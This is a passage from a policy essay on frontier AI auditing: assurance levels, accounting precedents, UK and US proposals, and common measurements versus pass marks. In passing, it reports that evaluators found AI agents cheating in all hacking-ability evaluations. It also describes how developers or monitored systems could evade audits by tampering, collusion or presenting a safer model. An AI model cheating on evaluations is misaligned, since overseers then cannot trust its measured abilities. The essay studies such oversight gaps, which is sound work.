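The assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* deal with a different part of the problem, the strength of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues designed them for the companies that develop the most capable models. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

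| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the audit can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any concealment |
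| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model and any process | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
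| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware and buildings, at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to cheat |

At level 1, an auditor could report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor relies mostly on the company's own claims for everything else, and people in some professions wouldn't call this an audit.

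At level 2, the auditor reruns some of the company's tests, checks that staff followed the release procedure, and confirms that the tested model is the one customers use. A company that quietly tested a safer version would probably pass level 1 but might fail level 2.

Level 3 covers the whole company, with monitoring that continues between the auditor's visits. It would address what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness, in which an auditor examines the safest product and misses a riskier one built for a single customer. Someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

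Level 4 is meant for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Several teams would work independently, check the chips for tampering and arrive unannounced. Brundage and colleagues have in mind agreements such as one between the US and China, in which neither side would trust the other's claims.

In January, they expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic suggests that an evaluator can now get some of what level 2 requires, at least from a willing company.

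The levels would stop a developer from presenting three weeks of testing as if it were three years of oversight. But they don't set the scope, the measurement or the pass mark, so two level 2 audits could still test for different dangers. The names may also mislead, because "high assurance" refers to the auditor's confidence in the conclusion, even if the conclusion is that a company's safeguards are poor.

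### What accountants can offer

The accounting profession already has licences, peer review and a familiar form of report, and it works across borders. The AICPA's draft criteria and its pilot with AIUC show that the profession wants to do AI audits. ACCA, a global accountants' association, asks policymakers to endorse standards for assessing AI that are as consistent between countries as practical, and to address the gap between what people expect of an AI assessment and what it can do.

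But accountants know more about collecting evidence than about whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. They would need AI specialists on the team, and the specialists would probably have to design the tests.

The history of financial auditing also has some warnings. Arthur Andersen had a reputation to protect when it signed off on the accounts of the energy company Enron, and it collapsed after the fraud came out. The US created the PCAOB only after such scandals. Brundage and colleagues draw several lessons for AI:

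- Companies that choose and pay their own auditors put pressure on them even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the auditor wants to be hired again.
- Other rules treat a client that brings in more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. AI has so few leading developers that this may be impractical. An auditor with eight equal clients would already get 12.5% from each.
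- Audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign the findings personally.
- If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal.
- General principles about what an audit must achieve can stay in place for years, while the detailed methods change.

They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't make them dependent on their clients. The simplest improvement for the bank would be to let its supervisor pick the auditor from a list, while the bank still pays a fixed fee. The auditor would then have less reason to please the bank, but the supervisor would have more work and some responsibility for a bad choice.

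### Britain starts with the auditors

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to improve AI audits in the UK: certifying or registering individual auditors, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. The department chose to start with individual auditors.

One argument against certifying AI testing processes now is that standards are still developing, so certification could suggest agreement that doesn't exist. Certification is also static, so a firm with a certified bias test would find it harder to switch to a better one. And it can be slow and expensive. Under an older scheme for cybersecurity products, certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided against it because of the cost.

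The department has since set up a consortium. According to *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, from the British computing institute BCS, the consortium will write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and work out what information auditors need from the companies they audit. BCS leads the work on the profession. The National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute work on measurement, and the trade association techUK leads an industry group, as techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* explains. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

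Starting with auditors' training and qualifications makes sense while the tests are changing, because a well-trained auditor can learn a new test. It also responds to a real problem, since the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. But it does little for comparability in the short term, because two auditors with the same qualification could still measure different things at two banks. The roadmap also described an official professional standard as possibly premature.

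The AI Security Institute may do more for comparability through Inspect, its free software for testing models. Several other countries' institutes and some independent evaluators already use it, so they can at least run the same test in the same way. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want the institute to also help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, which they acknowledge would go beyond its current remit. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, could then certify the firms that meet the requirements.

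In its October plan, the AI Security Institute says it wants to work out good technical practice with developers rather than impose requirements. It sees a need for this work because AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks, and some risks now appear while a model is still in development. The institute has tested models for three years, so it probably knows better than most public bodies which practices are realistic.

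A voluntary approach depends on the companies' goodwill, and sometimes on another government's, because the institute has no legal power to demand a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the White House reportedly asked developers in September to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days.

### The proposals in Washington

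A Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives in July, and it became one of the main proposals in the autumn debate. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The bill would require large developers to have an outside auditor certify that they follow their own published frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organisation". That organisation would assess whether the company's framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

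The second check would close the largest gap in the Illinois audit, because a developer could no longer do well by promising little. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes that the bill licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers could then change their tests as models change. But someone still has to decide what "acceptable" means. If each verifier decides separately, developers will have a reason to look for the most lenient one, unless the licensing office compares the verifiers' work.

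The bill that Politico published on 16 October would drop the licence. Anthropic had been circulating it in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A reasonable argument for doing without licences at first is that few people can test the most capable models, and a slow licensing office could keep out those who work at universities or small non-profits. But without a licence, the government has nothing to take away from an evaluator who does poor work. Anthropic said it would rewrite the bill's wording on overriding state laws, which is a separate issue.

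A possible compromise is to license only the lead auditor. Brundage and colleagues would let unaccredited people do limited technical work under an accredited auditor, which would also help train new auditors.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes furthest towards common pass marks. Under this proposal, federal agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Examiners would work inside the companies. Developers could then no longer use six different thresholds for biological weapons. Six months is very little time if the agencies first have to agree on how to measure the hazard.

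Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had suggested a US-led body similar to FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. The companies know their models best, but they would be helping to set the standards by which they are judged. Manheim and colleagues think industry-led standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts. The voluntary commitments to the White House have the same weakness, although Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers one such document in many ways a positive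 step towards self-regulation.

Some states have moved faster than Congress. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new California laws. One has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for AI verifiers, and the other creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from selling AI audits. Virginia is studying a licence. If each state adopts different criteria, a developer may need several audits whose results can't be compared.

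### Whether it is too early for common standards

Much of this disagreement is about timing. A standard written now could lock in weak tests. Once a company can pass by meeting a list of requirements, it has little reason to look for problems that aren't on the list, and its auditor has little reason to raise them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related objection to OpenAI's proposed federal framework, pointing out that its audits and comparable reports depend on methods that don't exist yet.

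Waiting to adopt a common standard also has drawbacks. Until one exists, audited firms choose their own tests and can shop around for an auditor who accepts them. Researchers also learn less about which safeguards work, because they can't compare results from incompatible audits. The wait could be long. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want remains notoriously difficult, despite years of work by universities, companies and governments.

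One way to make AI audits comparable is to standardise the measurements and let each firm keep its own pass mark. Financial accounting already works like this. Companies in the same country measure revenue and debt under the same rules, but no rule sets a minimum profit. An auditor can give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company that lost a billion dollars, and investors decide whether the loss is acceptable.

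Suppose three banks all measure the share of fraud reports that reach a human within two replies. The first scores 96% against its own pass mark of 95%, the second 91% against 90%, and the third 84% against 80%. All three pass their own audits, but a customer can see that at the third bank, about one report in six doesn't reach a human within two replies. Each board still decides how much risk to accept, but it can no longer hide that decision by reporting only that the bank passed.

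Using the same measurements across audits would probably reduce confusion more than using the same pass marks, because readers can correct for different pass marks more easily than for different measurements.

This arrangement resolves the concern about waiting only where a decent measurement exists. Banks, for example, could agree on a hand-over rate within months. A common score would be premature for an agent that negotiates contracts for a week or an assistant that gives debt advice. Auditors of such systems could still disclose the same facts under the same headings while they try different tests.

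A common measurement has to include rules for computing limits and for cheating. In 2026 the AI Security Institute showed that an agent's measured ability changes when evaluators let it use more computing power. It also found cheating in all its evaluations of models' hacking abilities. Two evaluators could therefore run the same test and get different results because one set a lower computing limit or missed the agent's cheating.

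Companies could also still improve their hand-over rate artificially, for example by transferring everybody to the fraud desk. Reporting the average wait alongside the hand-over rate would expose this. Auditors should also reserve some time for tests they choose themselves, because a company can't prepare for a question it hasn't seen.

Letting each firm set its own pass mark is hardest to defend for harms such as an epidemic, where the people at risk have no say. For these harms, a government should set a minimum, and each firm could then be stricter. Common measurements would help the government choose that minimum, because a regulator with two years of comparable results would have to guess less than one choosing today. If the danger is severe enough, the government may have to set the minimum before it has those results.

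New York City's hiring law showed that a shared formula isn't enough. Someone also has to check which firms should be reporting and decide what happens when they don't.

Measurements will also have to change, and each change can break the comparison with earlier years, as happened with the transparency index. The standard could include a review date, and firms could report both the old and the new measurement for a year. If banks started counting hand-overs within one reply instead of two, their scores would fall, but customers could see from the old measurement that the assistants hadn't become worse.
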